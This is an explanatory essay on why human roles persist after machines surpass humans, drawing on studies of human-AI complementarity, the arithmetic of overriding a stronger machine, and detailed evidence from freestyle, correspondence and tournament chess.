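# Which Human Roles Persist After Machines Become Better, and Why

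## What machine superiority means and why a human role can outlast it

Machines have overtaken the best humans at a growing list of tasks. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go professionals, in 2016, and poker programs surpassed the leading professionals soon afterwards. In radiology, translation and mathematics, machines now do parts of the work better than specialists.

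Some roles in these fields disappeared, some shrank and some grew. Grandmasters still earn a living from chess, and demand for radiologists has risen since 2016, when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them. Why a role lasted matters as much as whether it did, because a role can vanish when the law it rests on changes or when machines get better at the skill it rests on. Governments and AI developers also face the question of what a human role rests on when they decide what humans should do in supervising AI.

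### Three meanings of "better"

Machine superiority means that a machine does a defined task better than the best humans, on a stated measure and under stated conditions. A chess program is superior at winning games, but that doesn't mean it teaches chess well. People who call a machine "better" may mean that it scores higher on a benchmark, gets better results in real use, or wins in every situation, and evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

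In software, a benchmark score can overstate the usefulness of AI's work by about a factor of two. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems from real projects, and an automated grader marks each answer by running tests. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three of those projects to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them what had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. The AI systems date from 2024 and 2025 and had only one attempt at each problem, with no feedback, so the result does not set a limit on what AI can do.

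The gap can be wider when an untrained person operates the machine. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK. Three language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than a control group that mostly relied on web searches and their own knowledge. Many users left out symptoms, and many did not take up the model's correct suggestions. The study used models of the GPT-4o generation, and newer ones may be better at drawing out the missing details.

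Saying that a machine beats humans in every case is a much stronger claim than saying it beats them on average. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) separates these claims for yes/no judgments, such as whether a patient has a disease. A machine has an average advantage if it is right more often overall. It meets a stricter condition, taken from the psychologist Paul Meehl, if it is better both at detecting the disease and at ruling it out. Even then, there can be "broken leg" cases, in which the human is right and the machine is wrong. The name comes from Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a man's weekly trip to the cinema but doesn't account for his having just broken his leg.

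A model that is more accurate than people overall can still be wrong where they are right. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared a small language model, GPT-5-mini, with members of the public on questions of knowledge, factual accuracy, long-document reading and deception. The model was right on 68.9% of questions, and the humans' majority vote was right on 49.9%. Yet the humans were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, and the humans were slightly more accurate on one of the deception datasets.

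### Measuring the gap in chess

Few fields have a measure of superiority as clear as the Elo rating in chess. If a player's opponent has a rating *d* points higher, the player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

Two equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5. A player rated 400 points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/11, or about 9%. Magnus Carlsen led the human list in December 2026 with 2804 points, and ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) put Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura 12 points behind him. That gives each of them an expected score of 48% against Carlsen, so under the formula, games between these three are close to even.

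The technology site TechSpot puts the chess engine Stockfish's rating at around 3653, about 770 points above Carlsen's career peak of 2882. Dividing 770 by 400 gives 1.925, and 10 to that power is about 84, so Carlsen's expected score at his peak would be 1/85, or roughly 1%. Over a hundred games, he could expect about two draws and no wins.

That 1% is only a rough guide, because the two ratings come from different pools. The International Chess Federation (FIDE) rates humans on games against other humans, while engine lists rate programs on games against other programs. One list in *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (2026) is based on 808,907 games between 562 programs. The Elo formula uses only rating differences, so a list-keeper could add 300 points to every engine without changing any prediction about games between engines. Only games between humans and engines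 can link the two scales. Engines are clearly stronger, but the exact size of the gap depends on the list. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, both for chess variants that shuffle the starting pieces. Against those ratings, Carlsen's expected score at his peak would be about 0.1% or 0.4%.

### Tasks, roles and four kinds of human work

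A task is one piece of work, such as reading a scan. A role, such as radiologist, is a position that combines tasks, duties and standing. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) adds that an occupation combines many jobs, each with its own mix of tasks. Machine superiority is always a claim about tasks, and drawing a conclusion about a role from it requires more information.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) sets out the standard economic model, in which a firm assigns a task to labour or capital, depending on which costs less. A firm may therefore keep a person on a task that a machine does better if the person costs less, or give the task to a mediocre machine because it is cheaper.

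Four kinds of human work come up repeatedly in fields that machines have entered. Two of them are preparation and judgment under pressure. Preparation is work done before the decisive moment, such as a chess professional studying openings with an engine. Judgment under pressure means deciding in limited time without machine help. At the 2024 Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the world title, Rameshbabu Praggnanandhaa played an opening move that engines had long marked as flawed. According to TechSpot, his opponent had no memorised reply, had to think alone at the board, and lost.

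Accountability means being the identifiable person whom others can sue, sanction or dismiss over a result. A radiologist who signs a report is accountable for it even if software read the scan first. Taste means choosing among acceptable results, or deciding what is worth making, when there is no agreed way to score the options. METR's maintainers rejected some working code because of its style. Their standards were also partly personal, since they approved only 68% of the human-written changes that their own projects had previously accepted.

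### Four reasons a role can last

One reason a human role can outlast machine superiority is that a rule reserves it for humans, whoever performs better. The rule may be a law, a contract, an insurance condition or a sport's regulations, such as the ban on using engines during chess tournaments. A role reserved in this way should hold steady while the machine improves, differ between places that have the same machines but different rules, and shrink soon after the rule ends.

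People may also want a human to do the work. The test is whether they still choose the person when offered a better and cheaper machine. Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 US adults a version of this question, in a survey described in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Respondents supported automating 30% of occupations with current AI, and 58% when the question described AI that outperformed humans at lower cost. Much of the apparent attachment to human workers is therefore doubt about the machine, which fades as the machine improves. But opposition to automating clergy, childcare workers and therapists did not change.

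Spending is better evidence of a preference for human work than survey answers are. The economist Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, reports an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Bidders valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy, and an AI-generated print 21% more. Imas also points to Starbucks, which automated its cafes, then reversed course and hired more baristas per store. That case is harder to interpret, since customers may simply have got better service because there were more staff. The preference may also be unstable. The economist Gans (2026), in *Replaceable but Employed*, models workers and firms in a world where a public demonstration of a machine lowers the value of the human alternative, even before anyone loses a job.

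A third possibility is that cheaper output raises demand for the tasks that machines have not taken over. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb study jobs in which output is the product of the quality of each task, so one task done badly spoils the whole. Suppose a worker splits the day evenly between two tasks and does each at quality 1, for an output of 1 × 1 = 1. A machine then takes over one task at quality 0.6, which gives the worker twice as long for the other. If quality rises in proportion to time, output becomes 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Output rises even though the machine is worse at its task than the worker was.

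Whether employment then rises depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, puts the dividing line at a price elasticity of demand of 1, where a small percentage cut in price raises sales volume by the same percentage. If each worker's output doubles and the price halves, an elasticity of 1.5 multiplies sales volume by about 2.8, and the firm needs about 40% more workers. With an elasticity of 0.5, volume grows by only about 40%, and the firm needs roughly 30% fewer. Evidence that demand is protecting a role would therefore be a falling price, a sharply rising volume, and working hours moving into the tasks that remain. If volume is flat and headcount holds, something other than demand is protecting the role.

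This kind of protection also depends on some tasks remaining for the worker. Imas worries more about long-haul truck drivers than about management consultants, because driving makes up most of the trucker's job and a firm that automates it saves the whole wage. Gans notes in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the effect on pay becomes hard to predict once complete automation is a credible option for the firm.

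Finally, a human may still improve the machine's result. A famous possible example was the centaur team in chess, in which a human and one or more engines play as one side. Testing for such an improvement requires comparing the machine alone with the machine and a human together, on the same cases. Studies often compare assisted humans with unassisted ones instead, but a gain there shows only that the machine helps the human.

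### When overriding a stronger machine helps

An override is a human decision that replaces the machine's recommendation. Simple arithmetic shows how demanding it is to override well. Take a yes/no question that the machine answers correctly 95% of the time and the human 80% of the time, and suppose that their errors are independent. Out of 100 cases, the expected numbers are:

| | Human right | Human wrong |
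|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 76 | 19 |
| Machine wrong | 4 | 1 |

The human and the machine disagree in 23 cases. The machine is right in 19 of them and the human in 4, or 17%. If the human never overrides the machine, accuracy stays at 95%. Overriding it at every disagreement lowers accuracy to 80%, and overriding it only in the 4 cases where the human is right would raise accuracy to 99%.

The gain depends on telling the 4 cases where the machine is wrong from the 19 where it is right. Someone who corrects three of the machine's errors and wrongly overrides two of its correct answers gains one case in a hundred, and a third wrong override cancels that gain. To improve on the machine, the human has to be more than 4.75 times (19 divided by 4) as likely to override it when it is wrong as when it is right.

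Campagner and colleagues prove that if the machine is more accurate on average, and the final decision follows human and machine whenever they agree, then the pair is more accurate than the machine alone exactly when more than half of the human's overrides are correct. The proof does not assume independence. They then checked seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and made a final decision. In all four studies where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, the final decisions were less accurate than the AI alone. In the other three, the final decisions were more accurate than either alone, and the clinicians had initially been slightly more accurate than the AI. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, so the results are better evidence of how clinicians handle advice than of the quality of any product.

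In Campagner and colleagues' study of knee MRI scans, radiologists disagreed with the AI 507 times and kept their own answer in 440 of those cases. They were right in 202 of the 440, or 46%, and their final accuracy was 77%, compared with the AI's 80%. The radiologists seem to have overridden the AI freely but in the wrong cases. At least here, that explanation fits the figures better than the "dominance trap" the paper describes, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

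Having a program choose when to use human answers does not solve the problem. Xu and colleagues tested a sorter that sent questions to humans based on how confident the model and the humans were. A perfect sorter would have added 8.9 percentage points to the model's accuracy. Theirs added 0.4, a gain too small to distinguish from chance in the study. The gain was small because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right. The human participants were not experts, and the sorter might have done better with experts.

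Real errors are also less independent than the table assumes. If errors were independent, the accuracy figures in Xu and colleagues' study would imply that the humans were right and the model wrong on about 15% of items, but they observed only 8.9%. Questions that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. Assistance can increase this overlap. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that people's errors became more like the model's when it helped them. If the human in the table caught only 2 of the machine's 5 errors instead of 4, while still being right 80% of the time overall, the human would be right in 2 of 19 disagreements. Even overriding the machine in exactly those 2 cases would raise accuracy to only 97%.

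The human's information therefore matters more than the human's accuracy. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a model in which a human and an AI together outperform either alone over a range of AI capability, and that range narrows as their information overlaps. For example, a doctor who has examined the patient may usefully overrule a stronger machine that has seen only the scan. This is much harder for a second reader who has also seen only the scan.

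## Chess played by humans and engines together

A human and an engine playing chess as a team work from the same position, so any extra knowledge the human brings must come from outside it, such as from the opponent's habits, the engine's weaknesses or preparation before the game. Chess players have teamed up with engines since 1998, first in exhibition matches, then in open tournaments and in correspondence chess, where the rules allow engines.

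### From Advanced Chess to freestyle

Kasparov came up with the idea of pairing human players with engines. In a 2010 essay for *The New York Review of Books*, he recalled reasoning that computers are strong where humans are weak, and vice versa, so the two might do well as partners. In 1998, he played a match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in which each had a PC running a chess program during the game. This "Advanced Chess" match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. Kasparov said the machines had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. The match was early evidence that engines narrow the gap between players, but no engine played alone, so it couldn't show whether the pairs were better than their machines.

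In 2005 the website Playchess opened the format to everyone with a "freestyle" tournament that allowed any combination of people and computers. Several groups of grandmasters entered, each with several computers. Two Hydra machines, purpose-built chess supercomputers with 16 and 32 processors, also entered but failed to reach the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with US ratings of 1685 and just under 1400. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that they won the final 2.5–1.5 against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had his own computers and a colleague rated above 2600.

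Cramton and Stephen described their methods in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They had three ordinary computers and relied mainly on two commercial engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. Much of their contribution came before the game. In the first game of the final, Dobrov had found a good answer to their main opening, so for the third game they switched to a reserve line that Stephen had tested in hundreds of games on Playchess. At move 16 they played a pawn advance that Stephen had found in a correspondence game, in a position that opening books considered fine for Black. By then they had gained two minutes on the clock, while Dobrov had used about six.

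They also judged between the engines' suggestions. For each move they shortlisted candidates, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or from the engines' shared recommendations. Each of them investigated different lines, and they compared the engines' evaluations of any that looked promising. They knew how each program tended to evaluate certain kinds of position, and they tried to look further ahead than it had searched. At move 23 of the third game, almost every engine ranked a quiet pawn move first. They played a queen move instead, because it forced Dobrov to misplace his queen before he could advance his central pawns, and they made the pawn move one turn later.

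Finally, they decided where to spend analysis time. They used their lead on the clock to examine the plans available to each side. They were weakest in very complicated positions, where they could not finish the analysis before they had to move.

Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, a strong human with a machine and a worse process. One tournament is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, especially since the final was one win and three draws, so a single game separated the amateurs from the grandmaster. "Weak" also describes only how the amateurs played unaided. Stephen had a master's degree in statistics and worked as a database administrator, and both amateurs had studied openings extensively with engines.

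Both sides in the final had humans and engines, so it can't show that humans improved on engines. Another match in the same event is more useful. Dieb Fritz, an engine running without human intervention, had qualified where the Hydra machines failed. A grandmaster with a lesser machine then completely outclassed it, in the words of ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*. The grandmaster made up for weaker hardware, though again over only a few games.

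### Measuring the quality of freestyle play

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies the quality of chess moves, had far more games to work with. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he analysed all eight tournaments in the series, held from 2005 to 2008. He compared 850 performances from these tournaments, each of at least 100 moves, with 849 by computers alone from the same years. About half of the computer performances came from international computer championships and half from CEGT, a project that runs long matches between engines.

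Regan had a later engine, Stockfish 4, analyse every position to a fixed depth. He measured how often a player chose Stockfish's preferred move. He also measured the average error per move, meaning how much worse the chosen move was in Stockfish's evaluation. Because players make larger raw errors when one side is well ahead, he calculated a third measure that scaled the error to how lopsided the position was. For the error measures, he left out positions in which either side led by more than three pawns.

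If the two groups had been equally good, freestyle teams should have taken about half of the top places. In the ranking by agreement with Stockfish, they took 8 of the top 10, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. In the rankings by the two error measures, they took slightly fewer than half. Freestyle teams therefore seem to have found the later engine's top move more often, without making smaller mistakes overall.

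The computers' good results on errors came from CEGT's engines, which had more time than the freestyle players. CEGT matches allowed two hours for the first 40 moves, while freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game, plus a few seconds per move. This makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the humans. The agreement measure may favor them, though, since a team that follows the consensus of several engines will tend to agree with another engine. An earlier version of the study had a similar bias, which Regan removed. It used the engine Rybka 3 as the judge, and many of the teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka.

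### The same players with and without engines

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) asked which human skills matter once everyone has an engine. They compared the same people in three kinds of tournament. In conventional chess, players have no help. In centaur chess, they may consult an engine at any time. In engine chess, they select an engine, tune its settings and prepare its databases, and the engine plays the moves.

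The researchers collected every official centaur and engine tournament up to 2017 and identified 112 participants who belonged to FIDE. They added those players' conventional games from 2000 onwards. The players came from 39 national federations and had an average rating slightly above 1800, close to the worldwide average. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how each factor changed the chance of a win, a draw or a loss, while accounting for the opponent's rating, colour, age, time limits and other conditions.

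| | Conventional | Centaur | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in the main model | 4,929 | 905 | 122 |
| Share of games drawn | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| Average length (turns, both sides) | 80 | 100 | 140 |
| Effect of ordinary chess rating | Large | Almost none | None detected |
| Effect of past success with engines | Not applicable | More wins | Fewer losses |

In conventional chess, a rating 183 points higher (one standard deviation) raised the chance of winning by about 22 percentage points and lowered the chance of losing by about 16. In centaur chess, where humans and engines play together, the same players' ratings had no detectable effect on winning, and a 183-point difference changed the chance of losing by only about 2 percentage points. A Bayesian analysis, which can give evidence that an effect is absent, also supported the conclusion that ordinary chess skill made no material difference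 in centaur chess.

The engine's rating did not predict results either. Strong engines were free or cost about $60, so players had access to much the same ones, with only small differences between them. But a player without an engine would have lost.

A separate rating, which Krakowski and colleagues calculated from each player's earlier centaur or engine games, did predict results. A one-standard-deviation increase in this rating raised the chance of winning a centaur game by 7.6 percentage points and lowered the chance of losing an engine game by 8.4. Players with higher conventional ratings were no better at centaur chess, and there was weak evidence that they were worse at engine chess. The researchers found background information on 12 of the 20 tournament winners, and 10 of those 12 had studied computer science, data science or software engineering. Only six had an official chess rating,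 and those ratings averaged 1994, which is below expert level.

Skill at conventional chess had already stopped predicting centaur results in the 2005–2008 games. This does not seem to be because the best conventional players stayed away, since the average rating in 2005 was 2462 in centaur chess and 2487 in conventional chess, and the gap widened only later.

The positive finding is less secure than the negative one. Past results can predict future results because of any lasting advantage, whether or not it is a skill. Krakowski and colleagues also tested the number of engines a player had used before, and found that it too was associated with fewer losses in centaur games. But the paper lists no variable for hardware, so a player who always used a faster computer and had tried many engines would look skilled on both measures. The engine-chess estimate is based on 122 games, and it was no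 longer statistically significant when the researchers used only the 74 games for which they knew the engine's rating.

None of the study's three formats had an engine playing without human preparation, either. The study can show that some people run engines better than others, but not that a human and an engine together beat an engine alone.

### Correspondence chess

Freestyle tournaments became rare, but correspondence chess continued. Players have days or weeks for a move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) permits engines. CCLA, the Correspondence Chess League of America, lists the results of the first 32 world championship finals, and ICCF's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025) adds the 33rd. A selection shows the change:

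| Final | Years | Games | Draws | Decisive games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 85 | 26% | 63 |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 120 | 43% | 68 |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 136 | 54% | 62 |
| 26th | 2010–2015 | 136 | 82% | 24 |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 136 | 93% | 9 |
| 31st | 2019–2022 | 136 | 89% | 15 |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 136 | 88% | 17 |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 136 | 93% | 10 |

Even the few remaining decisive games are poor evidence of skill. In the 32nd final, the last-placed player lost 13 of 16 games, which were most of the final's 17 decisive games. A commenter in *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, a thread on the US Chess forum, ran a couple of those losses through Stockfish and found that the final positions were even. Edwards won the title with two more wins than losses, compared with twelve more for Hans Berliner in the 5th final, in the 1960s. In *Artificial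 intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards credits considerable luck and attributes one of his wins to a clerical error.

Nobody won a game through better play in the 33rd championship final. One of the 17 players, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, died in December 2023, and the ten opponents whose games against him were unfinished each received a win. The other 126 games ended in draws, so those ten players shared the title. Dronov's other six opponents had already drawn with him and finished half a point behind.

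Not long before, human research could still win games. Edwards describes a 2017 game against the Russian correspondence champion Evgeny Lobanov in which he played a new move he had prepared beforehand. The move seemed to lose a piece at low search depth, and only a longer analysis showed that it was strong. In another game, engines favoured a line that won a pawn but led to a drawn endgame, because Black could block the position. Edwards saw the blockade and chose a different endgame, which he won. In both games he looked further ahead than engines of the time could search, and he used an engine to check the tactics.

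Edwards tried something similar in the 32nd final, against Sergey Osipov. He planned to force a black pawn down the board one square at a time until White could attack on the other side. The pawn was on b6 at move 27 and did not advance to b5 until move 71. Edwards thought he could force it further, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules then allow a draw. He changed course, and the game ended in a draw at move 119. The Spectator reports that he had spent thousands of hours on it.

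### Whether the human still adds anything

The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Average Is Over*, and Kasparov both treated freestyle chess as a model for work in general, in which people who are good at collaborating with machines would prosper. In *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, a review of Kasparov's 2017 book, Collins recounts that Kasparov expected machines to remain better at chess for the rest of history but held that a good process could make a human useful to them.

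The writer Gwern Branwen thinks this was irresponsible. In comments reposted in *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), he argues that engines were always going to keep improving and that the human partner would soon become a net liability. He estimates that the centaur era in chess lasted barely a decade, and that it would have been shorter if more people had worked seriously on computer chess after Deep Blue. When a commenter objected that a game with fixed rules and no hidden information is a poor guide to other work, Branwen replied that Cowen and Kasparov had been happy to generalise from chess while it supported their view.

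Correspondence players fall in between. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, Edwards (2023) says that the new ideas and long manoeuvres in his recent games were "human inspired and directed" and that computers checked them. He thinks engines are weakest when the pawns are locked and a plan takes dozens of moves. In his paper on AI, he calls such positions the main remaining hope for humans, but the game he chose to illustrate them, the one with Osipov, was a draw. Some of his contribution now takes place away from the board. On the podcast Back in America, he describes training his own neural networks on top correspondence games, which is close to the tuning work that Krakowski and colleagues studied.

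Others think humans can contribute less. In *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, a computer-chess forum thread, Uri Blass replied to Uski (2023) that he would not be surprised if the final's only win came from a player miscopying the engine's move. In the last two completed finals, the most visible human effects on the results were one player's collapse, a clerical error and a death. Branwen's dating looks roughly right for play at the board, but the results don't establish his claim that humans make the team worse, because they fit equally well with humans adding a little or nothing.

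A high draw rate in correspondence chess doesn't show whether humans add anything to their engines' play. If chess is a draw with good play, two sides that play well enough will draw whether the quality comes from the engine or the human. Humans might also be improving both sides equally. Every player in a correspondence final is a human using engines, so the results include no engine-only score for comparison.

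A small advantage would be hard to detect even in a direct test. Suppose a centaur plays its own engine running alone, and wins 4% of games, loses 2% and draws the rest. It scores 51%, or about 7 Elo points better than the engine. It would take roughly 600 games for that advantage to be two standard errors above zero. The 136 games of the 33rd final took almost three years.

In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh (2024) simulated the partnership by pairing Maia, a program trained to imitate human moves, with the much stronger engine Leela, and found that the pair had high potential to outperform either program alone. This shows that a weaker, humanlike player can sometimes have the better move. A human player would still have to recognise those moments, which is also what makes overriding a stronger machine so difficult.

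A convincing test would give both sides the same engine, hardware and thinking time, and add a human to only one of them. Starting from unbalanced openings, with each side playing both colours, would produce more decisive games, which is why the Top Chess Engine Championship already uses such openings. Another comparison could give the engine-only side extra computing power worth as much as the human's time. But because both sides would have to use the same engine with the same settings, these matches couldn't measure skill in choosing and tuning an engine, which seemed to matter most in Krakowski and colleagues' data. Testing that skill would require a second match, with no human help during play, between an engine prepared by an expert and the same engine with its default settings.

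## Tournament chess between humans

Tournament players can use the same engines as correspondence players, but only before and after a game. FIDE's Laws of Chess forbid notes, outside advice and analysis on a second board during play. They also bar players from having an electronic device in the playing venue unless the arbiter approves it. Playing is therefore a reserved role, which engines cannot take over however much they improve.

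The rule visibly affects results. In the last completed correspondence final, nobody won a game through better play. At the halfway point of the 2026 world championship match in Geneva, the challenger, Javokhir Sindarov, led the champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, by two wins to none. Defector's *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* (2026) traces the first win to a miscalculation in the endgame. The contrast is partly due to the faster pace in Geneva, where the players had only two hours for their first 40 moves. But an engine would probably have caught the miscalculation within seconds.

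### The audience for human play

A ban that keeps engines out of a contest doesn't guarantee that people will watch it. Chess.com, the largest playing site, had 35 million registered accounts in June 2020 and more than 277 million by November 2026, according to *Chess is booming* (Averre, 2026). Many of those accounts are probably dormant, so the number of games is a better measure of activity. Users played almost 2.8 billion games in the third quarter of 2026, or about 30 million a day.

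These figures cover people who play chess, only some of whom follow professionals. Professionals' earnings are more direct evidence of demand for professional chess. Sindarov earned $120,000 for winning the 2025 World Cup, according to buzb.uz's *Javokhir Sindarov wins the Chess World Cup*. ChessBase's *The new Prize Money ranking* (2026) says most of the world's top players are millionaires, whereas professionals once barely earned a living. A grandmaster ranked 500th may earn much less than these top players.

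Engines did little to cause this growth directly. According to *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024), the best publicly available engines were level with the top human players between 2002 and 2006. The boom came more than a decade later, and Averre attributes it to the pandemic, the Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit* and smartphones. Engines may have helped indirectly by showing beginners their mistakes and spectators who is winning. But FIDE's president, Timur Turlov, told Averre that broadcasts still don't interest casual fans, who can't follow what is happening.

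People kept watching humans play even though engines were clearly stronger and their games were free to watch. Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion and now FIDE's deputy president, told Averre that even casual fans want to know who the best player is. Audiences seem to prefer a contest between humans, which the ban protects.

Commentators still work on chess broadcasts, but their job has changed. They once had to work out which side stood better, which an engine now does instantly. The official broadcast of the 2026 World Championship match combined three commentators with an AI move predictor, estimates of winning chances and graphics of time use, according to ChessBase's *World-class commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match* (2026). Commentators still have to explain why a position is good and what the players are probably thinking.

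For example, in the 2024 title match, Ding Liren, then the champion, moved a rook off an open file for no obvious reason. According to FIDE's *Gukesh* (2024), the grandmaster David Howell, who was commentating, inferred from Ding's speed that he had studied the position beforehand. Viewers could not have learned this from the engine's evaluation of the move.

### Preparing a surprise

Opponents have the same engines, so the engine's first choice rarely surprises them. The chess writer Peter Doggers told Bloomberg, as quoted by TechSpot, that players had given up on getting a clear advantage from the opening and were now going for surprises. In *Hand versus chip*, Speelman (2025), a grandmaster who twice helped challengers prepare for title matches, says that players look for these surprises further down the engine's list. They want a move that the opponent may have overlooked or discarded,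 and that is still playable even if an engine can find a good answer.

They then have to judge how hard each candidate move is for a person to answer. Engines generally assume that the opponent will reply well. Suppose move A leaves White ahead by 0.2 pawns whatever Black does, while move B leads to equality if Black finds the only good reply and to a 1.5-pawn advantage for White if Black doesn't. An engine ranks A higher, but against someone who misses the reply 30% of the time, B is worth 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 pawns on average, more than twice as much as A.

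The engine's evaluation leaves out the 30% probability. A grandmaster estimates it from experience of what strong players find natural, and from the opponent's habits and recent games. This advantage may not last, because Maia already imitates human moves, and a program trained on one player's games might estimate such probabilities better than a coach can.

Players also have to give the engine some direction when checking the idea. Speelman warns against being swept along by the engine, because a good evaluation is little help if the position is chaotic and the opponent plays something unexpected. A player therefore has to examine the replies a human might try, including bad ones the engine would dismiss. The German grandmaster Jan Gustafsson calls simply following the engine "hitting spacebar", after the key that plays its top move. Players who prepare this way can look strong until the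 opponent deviates, and then lose without understanding why.

Next, the player has to remember the analysis. Top players often play the first 10 to 20 moves from memory, according to TechSpot. If the opponent has two plausible replies at each turn, preparing one answer to each over ten moves produces 2^10, or 1,024, lines. With three plausible replies, the number is 59,049. Some lines lead back to the same position, which reduces the burden. Even so, players expect most of their preparation to go unused, according to Defector. Speelman describes another approach, which Carlsen often uses, in which the player aims for a playable position and fights from there without trying to remember everything.

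Once the game goes past the moves a player has memorized, the player has to decide at the board with only the ideas from preparation. By then the surprise may have used up much of the opponent's time. Gukesh spent more than 25 minutes working out Ding's rook move, over a fifth of the two hours available for the first 40 moves. In the 2026 Candidates Tournament, Sindarov left Hikaru Nakamura thinking for more than an hour, and Nakamura then made a losing blunder, according to Defector's *It's Time To Find Out If Gukesh Dommaraju Is Still A Champion* (2026).

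A surprise doesn't guarantee a win, though. Speelman's example is a 2024 Candidates game in which Praggnanandhaa surprised Ian Nepomniachtchi with a prepared idea, but Nepomniachtchi defended until the preparation no longer helped. Games can also turn long after the opening. In the last game of that year's title match, Gukesh played on in an equal endgame. His coach, Grzegorz Gajewski, said in an interview in ChessBase's *Grzegorz Gajewski shares insights on Gukesh's World Championship victory* that he considered it probably a draw. Ding then blundered, and Gukesh won the title.

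### What seconds and coaches still do

Players in title matches hire seconds, usually grandmasters, to help them prepare. Onmanorama (2024) lists eight people on Gukesh's 2024 team, including several seconds, Anand as a mentor and Paddy Upton, who looked after Gukesh's mental wellbeing. By then, engines had taken over much of what a second once did, such as checking tactics, providing practice games and finding mistakes afterwards.

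Seconds still look for the ideas. Rustam Kasimdzhanov, a grandmaster who has done this work, told DW that the dream is to find a position that his side knows and the opponent doesn't. Gajewski recalled on the blog of Chessify, a company that sells access to engines, that he was usually wrong, but that one or two cases in ten produced good ideas. He thinks players can still find interesting moves outside the engine's top choices.

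The search continues during the match, because each game reveals part of both players' preparation. In ChessBase's *We worked late into the night*, the German grandmaster Vincent Keymer describes working on Gukesh's openings from Spain with two other seconds, often late into the night. Engines make each line faster to check, but they also help the other team find an answer by the next game, so some of the time saved goes into checking more lines.

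Players rarely help a direct rival, as Keymer did with Gukesh. Sindarov also had an elite active player, Nodirbek Abdusattorov, among his helpers in 2026, according to ChessBase's *The hour of the seconds* (2026). Someone who faces the same opponents may be especially good at judging what those opponents will find difficult.

Coaching has also moved towards planning. Gajewski says that he mainly supplied Anand with new ideas, while with Gukesh he also discusses tournament strategy, draws up training plans and helps choose practice partners and seconds. Some of this difference is probably because Anand was an experienced champion and Gukesh a teenager. These accounts show that top players still want human help, but they don't show whether such teams have grown since engines became strong.

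### What players learned from chess computers

Most players never had a team, but with a chess computer they could play a strong opponent at home. Commercial chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but were practically unavailable in the Soviet Union until about 1989, partly because of a Western embargo on electronics. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) used this delay as a natural experiment, with data on about 20,000 players and more than 500,000 tournament games from 1970 to 2000.

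They compared changes in Western players' ratings with changes in Soviet players' ratings over the same years. In simplified form, their model was

rating of player *i* in year *t* = *α*ᵢ + *β* × access + age effect + *δ*ₜ

Here *α*ᵢ captures the player's long-run level, and *δ*ₜ captures anything that affected all players in that year. Access is 1 if chess computers were available in the player's region and 0 otherwise. The estimated effect of access, *β*, is about 11 Elo points. An 11-point advantage raises a player's expected score against an otherwise equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%.

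That is a small gain, but it is an average over everyone in a region, including people who never used a chess computer, so the gain for users was probably larger. Other changes in two such different regions could have affected the comparison, but the timing supports chess computers as the cause. Western and Soviet players followed similar trends before 1977, Western players then pulled ahead, and the trends converged again after 1989.

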